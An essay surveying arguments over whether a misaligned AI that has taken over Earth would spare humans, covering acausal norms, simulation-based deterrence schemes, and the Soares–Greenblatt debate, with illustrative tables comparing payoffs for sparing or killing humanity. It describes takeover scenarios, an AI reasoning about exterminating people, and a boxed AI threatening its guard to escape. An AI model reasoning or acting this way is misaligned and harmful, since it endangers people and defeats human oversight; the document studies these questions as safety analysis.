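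Even when everyone knows everyone's policy, the lemma doesn't pick out good norms, because x can be any statement. Let x be "every new superintelligence kills the species that built it". If the superintelligences all adopt the matching policy, the same six lines prove x. A commenter on Demski's post compares the lemma to an assurance contract, in which each signatory promises to pay for a project if enough others sign. If everyone signs, the project is funded whether or not it is worth funding, so the signatories have to judge that separately. Critch suggests that moral philosophers do something similar when they reflect on whether a norm would survive everyone's reflection, and support it if it "checks out". But they choose between norms by checking them, and the lemma doesn't provide a way to do that.

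The lemma also does not show that an arbitrary AI would adopt the conditional policy. Demski calls Critch's policy a fixed strategy for a known game, since someone has to define "cooperation" before anyone can follow the policy. Even an AI that understood the game could choose a different strategy.

The alternatives are easiest to see among programs that play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will. According to *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026), Payor's condition for two agents is logically equivalent to FairBot's. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) proves that a program following Payor's condition cooperates with a copy of itself and with a program that cooperates unconditionally. The discussion of that proof includes PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent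 will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with other PrudentBots but exploits programs that cooperate unconditionally.

Both programs can cooperate with their equals, so the prospect of such cooperation gives a superintelligence no reason to prefer FairBot's policy to PrudentBot's. But the choice could matter a great deal to humans who had lost control of their planet. If they could not retaliate, they would be in much the same position as the unconditional cooperator, which FairBot cooperates with and PrudentBot exploits.

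### Why Critch expects norms about boundaries

Critch uses the idea of a Schelling point to explain why he expects some norms rather than others. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) gives the example of two people who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day but haven't fixed a place. Both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten strangers join in, the tower becomes an even safer guess, and that confidence encourages more of them to go there. Critch thinks norms spread in a similar way, because a common norm is the obvious one for civilizations to agree on, and their agreement makes it more common.

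He expects respect for boundaries to be one of these obvious options. He uses "boundary" to mean anything that roughly separates the causes and effects on one side from those on the other, in physical space or in an abstract space such as a computer network. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall, the separation between two social groups that avoid each other, and a national border. Respecting a boundary means approaching it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side.

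Critch contrasts the rule that you should get someone's consent before entering their home with the rule that you should find out and copy each season's fashions. Most people feel that the first is more important, and he thinks this is because it protects a boundary. Some boundaries are less visible. If someone opens their mind to you so that you can influence their beliefs, you should give them true and helpful beliefs rather than false or harmful ones. Separate companies shouldn't have unrestricted access to each other's bank accounts. Alien civilizations should get our consent in some way before they visit Earth, and those that can't reach us physically should get it before they fill our surroundings with copies of themselves or their ideas.

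Critch gives two main reasons why distant civilizations might agree on rules that protect boundaries. First, moral beings can't exist or function without boundaries, so every civilization has some to protect. Second, a boundary such as a fence or skin is a physical fact rather than a matter of taste like fashion. Other civilizations would also know what it is like to have an inside and an outside, so it is easy to imagine many other beings thinking about the same rule.

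Critch makes a similar argument about survival. Most existing species want to survive, so most wouldn't support a rule against it. He therefore doubts that cosmic norms would forbid a species from trying to survive. But a rule that permits humans to try to survive may still permit an AI to stop them.

One reader thought boundaries added nothing to the simpler idea of satisfying preferences. People object to intruders in their homes far more strongly than to unfashionable clothes, and the strength of that preference may be all that makes the home special. This is a fair alternative explanation of human norms, but boundaries have a practical advantage for civilizations that are not in contact, because it is easier to guess that an unknown species has an inside and an outside than to guess what it likes.

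A harder problem is deciding whose boundaries count. Critch's first example of a boundary is a cell membrane, yet people destroy billions of bacterial membranes without consent when they wash their hands. Every civilization could sincerely endorse respect for boundaries and still disagree about whose boundaries to respect. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* makes a similar point about theft. A civilization happy to rob outsiders might find "stealing is bad" an unnatural way to put the question. It would consider stealing from its own group and stealing from outsiders separately, and agree with similar civilizations that the first is bad and the second is good.

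The Paris example also works best when each friend knows that the other is trying to guess where to meet. If you lose your phone and your friend doesn't know, they may be waiting somewhere they named in a message you never received. *Schelling Goodness* assumes this shared knowledge as part of a thought experiment and doesn't claim that real civilizations have it. It also warns that calling an act "Schelling-good" is not the same as calling it good. "Schelling-good" means that a vast and varied population would converge on the answer "good".

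### Objections to acausal normalcy

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked Critch why distant civilizations would settle on norms. Each could instead work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome by how much the civilization wants it), and merge that function with everyone else's. They would then all pursue one combined goal and would need no rules about who may enter whose territory. Dai said he couldn't tell which outcome to expect, and added that many of the parties might be misaligned AIs.

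Critch replied that merging leaves a civilization vulnerable, so it needs boundaries before it can merge safely. The merging parties have to decide whether to add or multiply their utilities, and what to do about a "utility monster", a party that has rewritten itself to have exaggerated preferences to take more than its share.

A small example shows why that decision matters. Two civilizations divide a galaxy into shares *s* and *t*, which add up to 1. Each values its share in proportion to its size, but the second has rewritten itself to want everything a thousand times as strongly. If they maximize the sum of their utilities, *s* + 1000*t*, the second civilization gets the whole galaxy. If they maximize the product, *s* × 1000*t*, each gets half, however strongly the second wants its share. Critch cites Scott Garrabrant's observation that adding utilities is more like having no boundary,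 while multiplying them is more like having one.

Even with multiplication, a civilization that could win a war can get a larger share. In the standard version, John Nash's, the parties multiply their gains over what each would have without a deal. Suppose the second civilization could seize 0.6 of the galaxy in a war that left the first with nothing. They would then maximize *s* × (*t* − 0.6), which gives the first civilization 0.2 and the second 0.8. If they had ruled out conquest beforehand, each would have received half. A rule against crossing borders therefore protects the weaker side only if it comes before the merger, which supports Critch's claim that boundaries are more fundamental than utility functions. He adds that a merged utility function would last only if no group of civilizations could unite to overthrow it.

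This reply doesn't show that boundaries would survive the merger. Two companies keep separate accounts while they negotiate, but once they have merged they may share everything. Critch has a good case that civilizations would need boundary norms to deal with each other at all, but a weaker case that those norms would still hold after the deals were done.

Another commenter accepts that civilizations might reach common norms but doubts that these norms would match human morality. Human moral philosophy probably contains biases that come from our species and its circumstances on Earth, while cosmic norms might depend on conditions we know nothing about. For example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals, in which case we break an important norm every time we draw one. The commenter also thinks it is far from clear that boundaries would play a key part, because Critch has produced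 few mathematical models to support the idea.

Critch's essay partly answers this. He expects civilizations to disagree internally about what the norms are, and expects the norms to allow civilizations to take their time. Everyone would probably also prefer a norm against making the rules impossible to discover in the time allowed, so nobody could fairly blame humans for failing to guess a rule about spirals. That gives us less reason to fear punishment, but it doesn't establish that the discoverable norms are the ones we already like.

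The commenter Vladimir Nesov raised a third objection. He argued that norms may hold among established powers that have had time to reason about each other and reach an equilibrium, but that a civilization building its first superintelligence is nowhere near one. He compared humanity to foolish explorers entering a jungle, who may be eaten even if parts of the jungle are at peace with each other. Critch agreed, and replied that humans seem quite likely to destroy themselves with AI fairly soon and that acausal norms don't change this.

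### Critch's own view of what this means for AI

Critch also strongly doubts that AI systems would find and follow acausal norms of their own accord, and he writes that readers looking for a solution to AI safety won't find one in his essay. People already treat each other badly in ways that almost any moral code forbids, and even a norm that held throughout the cosmos could be broken, since it wouldn't be a law of physics. He hopes, more modestly, that thinking about these norms will make humans somewhat kinder and more respectful to each other.

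An AI could fail to discover the norms, or it could discover them and not obey. The second failure is more worrying, because if humans can work out the basic idea, a superintelligence probably will too before long. A reader asked Critch whether an AI that stayed out of the acausal economy would be acting against its own interests. If so, even a paperclip maximizer would have a self-interested reason to obey the norms.

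## The argument that self-interest would lead a misaligned AI to spare humans

A paperclip maximizer could have a selfish reason to leave humans alive even if Critch is wrong about how civilizations reach their norms. An AI that has taken over Earth can't rule out that an older power observes it or can predict what it will do. That power might treat the AI according to how the AI treats beings weaker than itself. To spare humans, the AI would have to give up perhaps a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. Even a small chance of a modest reward could be worth more to it than that.

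An AI without goodwill could follow this reasoning as long as it can't rule out an older power, even if it doesn't think one probably exists. Some versions of the possibility are very hard to rule out. For example, a simulator could control every instrument the AI used to look for it.

Why an older power would care what happens to humans is less obvious. It might be benevolent, or it might want to know what sort of neighbour the AI would make. After a takeover, humans can neither reward the AI nor retaliate, so its treatment of them is good evidence of how it treats anyone it can safely ignore. The AI could also gain from a general practice of sparing the weak, because it is weaker than the older power and may one day build successors that become more powerful than it. But *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, one of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,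 says there is no particular reason to expect simulators or aliens to favour an AI that treats humans well.

### Judgment from the level above

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are you living in a computer simulation?* gave an early version of the argument. If simulated people can build computers, they can run simulations of their own, so reality may have many levels. The people on each level would be something like gods to those they simulate, since they could watch everything in the simulation and override its laws of physics. But they might be simulated too, and no civilization could be sure that it was at the "basement" level, which nobody simulates.

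Everyone would then have to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, "based perhaps on moral criteria". Even the basement civilization would have some reason to behave well. The other civilizations could work this out, which would give them more reason to behave well, and Bostrom calls the result "a truly virtuous circle". But the same reasoning would apply to any standard the simulators used, so if they rewarded ruthlessness, the civilizations below them would have reason to be ruthless.

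The paper also mentions that simulating even one highly advanced civilization might take so many resources that simulators stop when their subjects are about to become one. This would weaken the deterrent, because an AI that expected the simulation to end whatever it did would have little to lose inside it. Only a reward outside the simulation could still influence the AI.

Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) gives an AI that accepts that simulations are common a reason not to be confident that its own world is real. In the paper's thought experiment, Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him, in surroundings that look the same. They will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it exactly as likely that he is the duplicate as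 that he is the original. If he fears torture enough, he should surrender, even though nobody can reach the original.

Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's usually rest on confusing risk with uncertainty. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is a risk of known size. Under uncertainty there may be no basis for any particular number, and splitting one's belief evenly assumes knowledge that one doesn't have. An AI that agreed with Weatherson might have no definite probability of being in a simulation. That wouldn't justify treating the probability as zero, but it would make it much less clear that the AI had to act on the possibility.

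### From philosophy to deterrence

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed putting a rogue AI in Dr. Evil's position. In his example, an AI accidentally released in 2040 wants to carry out a calculation to 400 decimal places, and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it. Nelson would publicly promise in advance that, if humanity ended up with a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI with the same beliefs and observations, and run the copy until it had to decide what to do about humans. He would switch the copy off if it attacked them, and let it finish the calculation if it rewrote its own code to become friendly. The rogue AI of 2040 would have read the promise on the internet, and couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy.

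Nelson thought the plan had only a small chance of working, but was worth trying given the stakes. His blog post *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists ways the plan could fail. The AI might be unable to conceive of being in a simulation. It might regard the promise as coercion, and either ignore it on principle or retaliate. Other arguments about simulation might outweigh this one, making the AI's behaviour hard to predict. Nelson also remarks that humans never change what they do because of simulation arguments, and that the reasons for this may apply to other powerful minds too.

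One commenter on Nelson's plan pointed out that a rogue AI would have an incentive to make itself unable to understand such threats before it first looked at the outside world, because threatening it would then be pointless for anyone who simulated it. The commenter suggested that simulators could remove this incentive by carrying out the threat even against an AI that had done this. But each side would then be trying to commit itself before the other, and it isn't clear which would succeed.

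*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) uses "anthropic capture" as the general term for an AI trying to behave in ways its simulators would reward because it thinks it might be in a simulation. This can happen even if no human has made a promise and no simulator exists.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) compares an AI's belief in simulators to an off-switch that the AI can't stop anyone from pressing. An AI might arrive at this belief by counting itself as one of many AIs, most of them simulated, rather than as one of the minds on Earth. The paper warns that the belief wouldn't be entirely stable by default. The AI would also be acting on what it believes its simulators want, so if it guessed wrong, the same belief could lead it to harm humans.

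An AI could use this reasoning on people too. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong in which an AI locked in a box tries to get its guard to release it. It tells the guard that five minutes ago it created a million conscious copies of him, that all of them are hearing the same message, and that it will torture the copies if he refuses. If the AI is telling the truth, the guard is almost certainly one of the copies. Anyone who thinks he should still keep the box shut has some reason to expect a superintelligence to resist similar pressure. The comparison is weaker if the superintelligence receives an offer instead of a threat, because giving in to a threat invites more threats, whereas an agent usually has no reason to discourage offers of things it wants.

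### A message to young AIs

Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) addresses the argument directly to the AI, mainly to a "Young AI" that has begun to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent. Turchin considers this the most dangerous stage, because humans might still stop the AI and it has rivals to worry about. He expects such an AI to read what people have written about AI before anything else. He thinks much of that literature amounts to advice on how an AI can deceive its owners and take over the world, so he wants the AI to find better advice as well.

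Turchin asks the AI to use one millionth of its resources to act as a benevolent AI would. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, that would be the energy of about 100,000 stars. He argues that doing this would raise the AI's chance of survival by more than one in a million. Merely sparing humans might take a billionth of its resources, but Turchin asks for about a thousand times that because he wants people to flourish and their numbers to grow.

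The message contains around 40 independent arguments, many resembling Pascal's wager, and none has to be likely by itself. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, and the chances really were independent, the probability that at least one was right would be about 4 per cent. But several depend on somebody rewarding benevolence towards humans, so they could fail together. Arguments for killing humans would also add up in the same way.

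Turchin answers two standard objections to such wagers. The first is that an AI might ignore every tiny chance of a huge reward to protect itself from manipulation. He replies that some of the chances aren't tiny, since an AI that accepted Bostrom's reasoning might think it more likely than not that it was in a simulation. The second objection is that there could be equally good wagers for killing humans, such as one based on a small chance that they will rebel if the AI lets them live. He replies that killing humanity is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares humans can still kill them later if it discovers a good reason to.

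This is a good reason for an uncertain AI to wait, even if it has no idea what older powers want. But it is a reason to keep the option of having humans around, which may not require keeping them alive. Detailed records from which the AI could later recreate people might preserve most of that option with fewer resources. In one heading of his message, Turchin even asks the AI to "kill us in reversible way". He estimates that publishing the message improves humanity's chances of survival by on the order of 1 per cent.

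Matolcsi proposes giving ten planets to simulated AIs that leave humans in peace, whereas Nelson's scheme threatens to switch the AI off. To qualify, the AI must rewrite its own code so that it never harms humans, and must do so before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is real. Matolcsi would still give two planets to an AI that killed people's bodies but kept them running as uploads. If civilizations like ours rarely solve alignment, those that do could compensate by running more simulations or offering more. Matolcsi wrote partly to answer Soares, who had argued that simulation schemes would not save us, but mainly to leave evidence for a future AI that some humans would keep this bargain. An AI that relies on powers that may already exist has no such evidence, and has to guess whether they exist and what they want. Humans can't make those powers more likely to exist, but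 they can make promises like Matolcsi's, which could have some effect even if no civilization arose before ours.

### When sparing humans pays

How large the chance of a reward has to be depends on what the AI stands to gain and lose. The following calculation is only an illustration, and neither the formula nor the choice of cases comes from the writers above. Let *c* be the share of its attainable resources that the AI gives up by sparing humans. Let *p* be the probability that some power rewards it for sparing them, and *q* the probability that some power rewards it for doing the opposite. Let *r* be the value of either reward, on the same scale as *c*. An AI that spares humans can expect *pr* − *c*, while an AI that kills them can expect *qr*. Sparing them is therefore the better choice when

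(*p* − *q*)*r* > *c*.

With the earlier figures of a billionth for the cost and a millionth for the reward, *p* must exceed *q* by more than 0.1 percentage points.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sparing humans, *c* | 1 billionth | 1 billionth |
| Value of the reward, *r* | 1 millionth | 1 millionth |
| Chance of a reward for sparing them, *p* | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of a reward for the opposite, *q* | 0.1% | 0.95% |
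| Expected gain, (*p* − *q*)*r* | 9 billionths | 0.5 billionths |
| **Better choice** | **Spare humans** | **Kill them** |

The chance of a reward for sparing humans is the same in both cases, and only the chance of a reward for doing the opposite differs. So showing that someone might favour mercy isn't enough. An AI that had no idea what older powers wanted might set *p* and *q* almost equal, and would then have almost no reason to spare anyone, however sure it was that such powers existed.

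The AI's decision theory affects which powers it includes in *p* and *q*. An evidential decision theorist, unlike a causal one, could include distant civilizations that predict its behaviour. Including them raises both probabilities but doesn't by itself widen the gap between them.

The size of the reward matters as much as its probability. Since *p* − *q* can't be more than 1, no probability is high enough to make up for a reward smaller than what the AI gives up by sparing humans. This is another of the failures Nelson lists. If the AI values every extra bit of the cosmos equally, and even the smallest concession carries a significant loss or risk, humans may be unable to offer enough in return.

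The AI could also lose more than a billionth of its resources by sparing humans. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that if other civilizations are expanding towards us, the AI could lose as much as one hundred-millionth (10 billionths) of its reachable resources in a year's delay. That loss is slightly more than the expected gain in case 1, so the AI would kill humans in that case too unless the reward were larger.

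An AI could lose far more by sparing people during the takeover itself. If killing a large number of people would raise its chance of winning from 90 to 91 per cent, holding back would lose it about a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain, which is 10,000 times the reward in the table. Matolcsi accepts that an AI in a hurry might use weapons of mass destruction if they gave it a better chance of winning. The argument from self-interest therefore mostly concerns what happens to the survivors.

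The argument works much better for an AI with a resource-satiable goal. Nelson's rogue AI wants to finish one calculation. Leaving Earth alone barely hinders it, but if someone switches it off it loses everything, so *r* is close to 1. The main downside of sparing humans would be the risk that they interfere, perhaps by building a rival AI. If that risk were one in a million, *p* would have to exceed *q* by only a little more than one in a million. Bostrom makes the related point that the older powers may care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is, which could depend partly on its decision theory and partly on how easily it can satisfy its goals.

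### What self-interest can and cannot secure

The argument depends on rewards because a misaligned AI may have no other reason to spare humans. Bostrom distinguishes prudential reasons, which should move any superintelligence, from moral reasons, which may move only an AI with moral motives. Prudential reasons apply more widely because AIs with different goals can want the same resources. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants gold obelisks could both use more planets. But a paperclip maximizer might understand that killing humans is wrong without caring, just as someone with no interest in chess can understand that a move is bad without caring whether anyone plays it.

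A misaligned AI could still have some moral motives. Matolcsi thinks training on human writing might well give an AI strong preferences about what happens to people, though perhaps not ones we would like. Such an AI might refuse to kill anyone even if it was certain nobody was watching. It might also insist on managing our lives according to a distorted idea of our good, and a bribe to leave us alone would then have to outweigh something it cared about deeply.

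An AI that spares humans purely for a reward has reason to spend as few resources on them as possible. It would keep a few thousand people in a sealed habitat rather than let eight billion live freely if it believed the older power would reward both equally. Matolcsi can discourage this by publishing a scale of rewards, but an AI that had never heard from an older power would have to guess how well it needed to treat humans.

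The motive could also disappear once the AI knows more about its situation. Bostrom illustrates this worry with a "veil of ignorance", behind which a self-interested agent may act much as a moral one would. A young AI is behind the veil because it can't tell whether anyone is watching. After it has spread across thousands of galaxies without meeting anyone, it may reasonably doubt that a simulator would run such a large simulation, and it will still have power over the humans on Earth. Turchin's point about irreversibility gives the AI a reason to wait until it knows more, but no reason to spare humans after that.

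Nelson and Matolcsi both try to prevent this by rewarding only an AI that rewrites its own code while it is still in doubt. An AI dealing with unknown older powers has no such instructions. It might work out that they would value a permanent commitment more than temporary good behaviour, and bind itself without being asked. But it would then give up the freedom to act on whatever it learned later, so it would need to think the reward was worth more than that freedom.

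## The argument that a misaligned AI would not be restrained

Nate Soares expects a misaligned AI to kill everyone even if it has the kind of decision theory that lets agents cooperate without contact. In a 2022 essay he argued that such agents cooperate only if it gets them more of what they want, and that people often mistake them for friendly ones. An agent like this would defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock will cooperate whatever the agent does. Soares thinks humans who build a misaligned AI by accident are in the rock's position, because they have already given the AI control of the planet and nothing they did depended on how it would treat them.

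Soares allows that an AI would treat the rock well if the agents it expected to deal with, or at least those holding most of the wealth, would judge it by how it treats rocks. Wealth matters because the AI would lose little by offending poor agents. Older powers could therefore protect humans in principle, but Soares argues that too few of them would offer enough to do so.

In the last section's notation, the AI gains by sparing humans if (*p* − *q*)*r* is greater than *c*, where *p* and *q* are the chances of a reward for sparing them and for doing the opposite, *r* is the size of the reward, and *c* is what the AI gives up by sparing them. Each objection to restraint is a reason to think that one of these quantities is less favourable to sparing humans.

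### Somebody has to pay

Soares thinks friendly aliens may well exist, but that a paperclip maximizer will do what they want only if it gets paperclips in return. Aliens could care about many things, and he asks why they would trade for humans' survival rather than for giant gold obelisks. If they want more flourishing civilizations, they can probably create them at home with fewer resources than it would take to bribe a hostile AI to keep ours.

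This objection mainly reduces *r*. In the earlier example, with *p* at 1 per cent and *q* at 0.1 per cent, a reward of a millionth was worth nine times what the AI gave up. If the aliens split the same budget equally among ten causes, the AI would do better by killing the humans.

Matolcsi answers that other humans would compensate the AI for sparing humanity. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Humanity may solve alignment in some branches, and the survivors there would care about Earth in particular. In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares accepts that such an offer could be worth something. If humanity survives in 1/*X* of reality and offers 1/*Y* of its universe, the AI gains when 1/(*XY*) of a universe is more than it gives up. Here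 1/*X* corresponds to *p*, and 1/*Y* to *r*. If humanity survives in one branch in a hundred and offers a millionth of its resources, the AI can expect a hundred-millionth, which is ten times the billionth it would usually give up to spare humans. If sparing humans delayed the AI by a year, and the resulting loss matched Matolcsi's highest estimate, the AI would only just break even.

Soares doubts that *X* is anywhere near 100. A person who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of solving alignment may be unsure about something that is the same in every branch, such as how hard the problem is. If it is too hard for us, we fail almost everywhere. Similarly, he argues, thinking there is a one-in-a-billion chance that something can travel faster than light doesn't mean thinking that one photon in a billion does. He gives the example of a humanity that is 75 quantum coin tosses away from success.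 Survivors would then occupy one branch in 2⁷⁵, and even if they offered their whole universe, it would be nearly forty trillion times too little.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths after a takeover, thinks this is far too pessimistic. He argues that even if Soares's work reduces the chance of a takeover by only one in ten billion, a single quantum event decades ago could have changed humanity's chances by about that much, because it could have led Soares's parents to have a different child. That is trillions of times more than Soares's figure of one in 2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that early quantum events could change who was born, and said his figure was more plausible for the last few years before a takeover than for the last few decades.

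But the deal still fails at Greenblatt's lower bound. If only one branch in ten billion survives, the survivors could offer all their resources and still provide only a tenth of what sparing humans would require. Greenblatt acknowledges that trade would be difficult with so few survivors.

He has more hope for aliens. He guesses that evolved species control about 1 per cent of reality and would spend a millionth of their resources on saving others from extinction, which again comes to a hundred-millionth of all resources. Soares doesn't dispute the 1 per cent, but he doubts that these species would spend so much on strangers rather than on species closer to themselves.

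Greenblatt replies that civilizations might treat rescue as insurance. Those that don't yet know whether they will solve alignment could all favour a rule that the ones that succeed set aside a thousandth of their resources to rescue the ones that fail. He thinks more than one in a thousand civilizations like ours would keep control of their AIs, even on fairly gloomy assumptions. At those rates, about a millionth of a universe would be available to rescue each civilization that failed, a thousand times the resources needed to spare humans.

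Soares objects that nobody would share an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Similarly, if humanity is plainly reckless, more careful civilizations would leave it out, and in a pool of equally reckless civilizations, nearly all the members might fail together. Greenblatt answers that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before starting to smoke. This answer works if the careful civilizations are updateless, since they have to keep contributing after they learn that they will never need to claim.

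The two disagreed less by the end. Soares thinks kind aliens might, for instance, buy stored brain scans from the AI and revive the people, but he regards this as charity rather than trade. Greenblatt agrees that kindness is more likely than insurance to save humans. His "wild guess" is that, if kindness alone doesn't provide enough, insurance has a 35 per cent chance of mattering given his own view of the risk from AI, and a 20 per cent chance given Soares's.

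### Powers with different demands

A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* suggests that the descendants of crows, whales or crocodile-like reptiles might have built superintelligences in histories where those animals developed technology instead of humans. These descendants might want an AI to look after their own relatives, and they might have far more to offer than humans if they had many more chances to arise. Matolcsi doubts they would care, because no crow fifty million years ago hoped that its descendants would reward other species for being kind to crows. Some people alive today, however, fear that AI will kill their families, and they would remember that fear if things went well.

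Even if Matolcsi is wrong about this, most such demands wouldn't cancel each other out. An AI could protect crows, leave humans alone and build obelisks on Mars, and be rewarded for all three. But a power that wanted to use Earth would raise *c*, because sparing us would mean turning down its offer. A power that wanted humans dead would raise *q*, and could remove the whole advantage of sparing them. Redwood Research finds it unclear why anyone would want this, but suggests that someone might use harm to humans as a threat. Such a threat would work only against a power that cared about us, so the existence of powers that care about us could also put us in danger.

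Another problem is that survivors in other branches don't know whether the AI that killed their counterparts wanted paperclips, corkscrews or obelisks. If it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goal, there are about 10³⁰ possible goals, far too many to pay separately. Matolcsi suggests that the survivors in each branch choose one goal at random. An AI whose goal arises in one losing branch out of 10³⁰ would then be paid in one winning branch out of 10³⁰. On average, it would do as well as if the survivors had known what it wanted.

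Soares objected that the survivors would mostly guess wrong, and would waste their rewards on AIs from imagined histories that almost never happen. Matolcsi replied with an example of two AIs. One wants paperclips and is simulated, while the other wants corkscrews and is in the real world. Both know that one of them is simulated, and that the simulated one will get ten real planets if it gives up one. Neither can tell whether it is the simulated one, so both give up a planet, even though the simulators never modelled the real AI.

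Matolcsi then proposed a bet, and while they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that misaligned AIs should be willing to take such offers if the simulations are convincing enough. He also suggests that simulators could wait until a real alien species nearby was about to launch a misaligned AI, and make their offer to that AI. His objection about how much anyone would give in exchange still stands.

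Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, points out that victorious AIs could run simulations too. They could simulate young AIs that pursue their own goals without interference, so that a real young AI would expect to be in one of those simulations rather than in one run by humans. Suppose humans win in one world in a hundred and run a million simulations. If the AI in each of the other worlds ran 100,000, about nine in ten simulated young AIs would be in simulations run by AIs. Matolcsi accepts that this would work in theory among ideal reasoners, but he thinks the reward would take far more resources than the simulation. Many humans would gladly give up several planets to save Earth. An AI that valued every planet equally would not make that trade, so it would find it hard to offer a larger reward than humans would.

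### Rewards an AI may not count

An AI that wants paperclips in the real world doesn't care how many copies of itself are in simulations. It places no value on simulated paperclips, so *r* is zero if the reward is given inside the simulation. The AI may then act as though its world is real, because its factories make paperclips it values only if that is true.

Matolcsi avoids this problem by offering real planets. To an AI that adds up its expected resources, being given ten planets for each of a million simulations is worth the same as being given ten million planets for one. Greenblatt adds that the survivors wouldn't need to run any simulations for such an AI, provided they could predict its behaviour accurately and reward it accordingly.

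An AI that relies on unknown older powers has no such offer. It might suspect that most simulators would leave any reward inside the simulation, or it might have a goal that concerns only the world it can see. Suppose nine-tenths of both *p* and *q* in the earlier example came from simulators whose rewards the AI doesn't count. The table compares this with a case in which the powers that would reward the AI divide their budget among a hundred causes. The figures are illustrative.

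| | Earlier example | Budget divided between 100 causes | Simulators not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reward for sparing humans, *p* | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a reward for the opposite, *q* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Value of the reward, *r* | 1 millionth | 10 billionths | 1 millionth |
| Expected gain, (*p* − *q*)*r* | 9 billionths | 0.09 billionths | 0.9 billionths |
| Cost of sparing humans, *c* | 1 billionth | 1 billionth | 1 billionth |
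| **Better choice** | **Spare humans** | **Kill them** | **Kill them** |

An AI that cares about its own experiences would take into account what happens to it inside a simulation. But if the simulators plan to give it bad experiences unless it obeys, Soares considers that a threat and expects a sensible agent to ignore it. Matolcsi says he only offers AIs deals that leave them better off. Another commenter suspects that an AI open to this sort of argument would lose everything to a swindler claiming to be a simulator, and so would never manage to take over. Greenblatt replies that a genuine trade differs from a swindle because the AI can expect to end up with more resources.

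An AI may also understand its situation better than we do, and have good reason to dismiss possibilities that seem open to us.

Matolcsi concedes that an AI might not take simulation arguments seriously, however much it stood to gain. Its goal might also be so repugnant that nobody who cared about humans would give it ten planets to pursue that goal. He would try to offer such an AI something harmless that it valued as much, but admits there may be no acceptable deal.

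### What a causal reasoner has reason to become

Soares's arguments apply even to an AI that is open to acausal trade. An AI that reasons causally is harder to influence from a distance, although it may have reason to rewrite its own code to become more cooperative.

Suppose someone will scan an AI tomorrow and give it 1,000 planets if the scan shows that it would later give up one planet in return. If the AI rewrites itself tonight so that it will keep its side of the bargain, it causes a favourable scan and gains 999 planets. But if the scan took place yesterday, nothing the AI does tonight can change the result, and giving up the planet would leave it with one fewer. A causal reasoner therefore has reason to make itself honour bargains based on tomorrow's scan but not on yesterday's.

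The AI's change has to affect the prediction as well as come before it. If no signal from Earth can reach a civilization, the AI can't influence that civilization's prediction, even if the prediction is made a million years from now. Acausal norms rely on predictions of this kind, so a causal reasoner may understand the norms fully and have no reason to adopt them, even when it is free to redesign itself.

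An AI might instead pick up an acausal decision theory during training, before it was powerful enough to redesign itself, and then see no reason to abandon it. Whether this happened would depend on how the AI was trained. Greater intelligence alone wouldn't necessarily lead a causal reasoner to the same theory.

Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over could well be a causal reasoner. A simulator can still influence such an AI, so he wants people to run actual simulations, even though predictions would be enough for other AIs.

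A causal reasoner that also ignored simulated rewards would have little to include in *p* and *q* except the civilizations it might one day meet.

### Paying before the deal is certain

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague, suggested that an AI could keep humans alive until it was smart enough to work out whether anyone would compensate it for doing so, and kill them if nobody would. It would then not have to keep leaving sunlight for Earth in the long term. Greenblatt replied that most of the loss from sparing humans comes earlier, while the AI is still expanding its industry, and Shlegeris agreed.

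Greenblatt also argues that an AI at that early stage may not be able to predict distant powers well enough for its choice to depend on what they would do. If those powers know this, they have no reason to reward that choice. The AI therefore has to bear most of *c* when it has least reason to expect a reward.

Greenblatt thinks a specific enough binding promise from humanity might help, but he doubts that promises are needed in most cases. Shlegeris would promise only to think carefully about the scheme once superintelligence exists. He finds acausal trade potentially frightening and doesn't want people to bind themselves unnecessarily.

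Wei Dai doubts that anyone could make a binding promise today. He compares such a promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the child would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi replies that an adult might keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. Dai answers that a rich person today hardly misses such a sum because extra money is of little use to them, but future people who wanted to fill the universe with as much value as possible would have a use for every planet.

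Matolcsi wanted to make a promise because he feared that his future self, safe and a million years older, would no longer think Earth was worth ten planets. He has since agreed with Shlegeris that nobody should promise specific actions until people understand how to deal with acausal blackmail.

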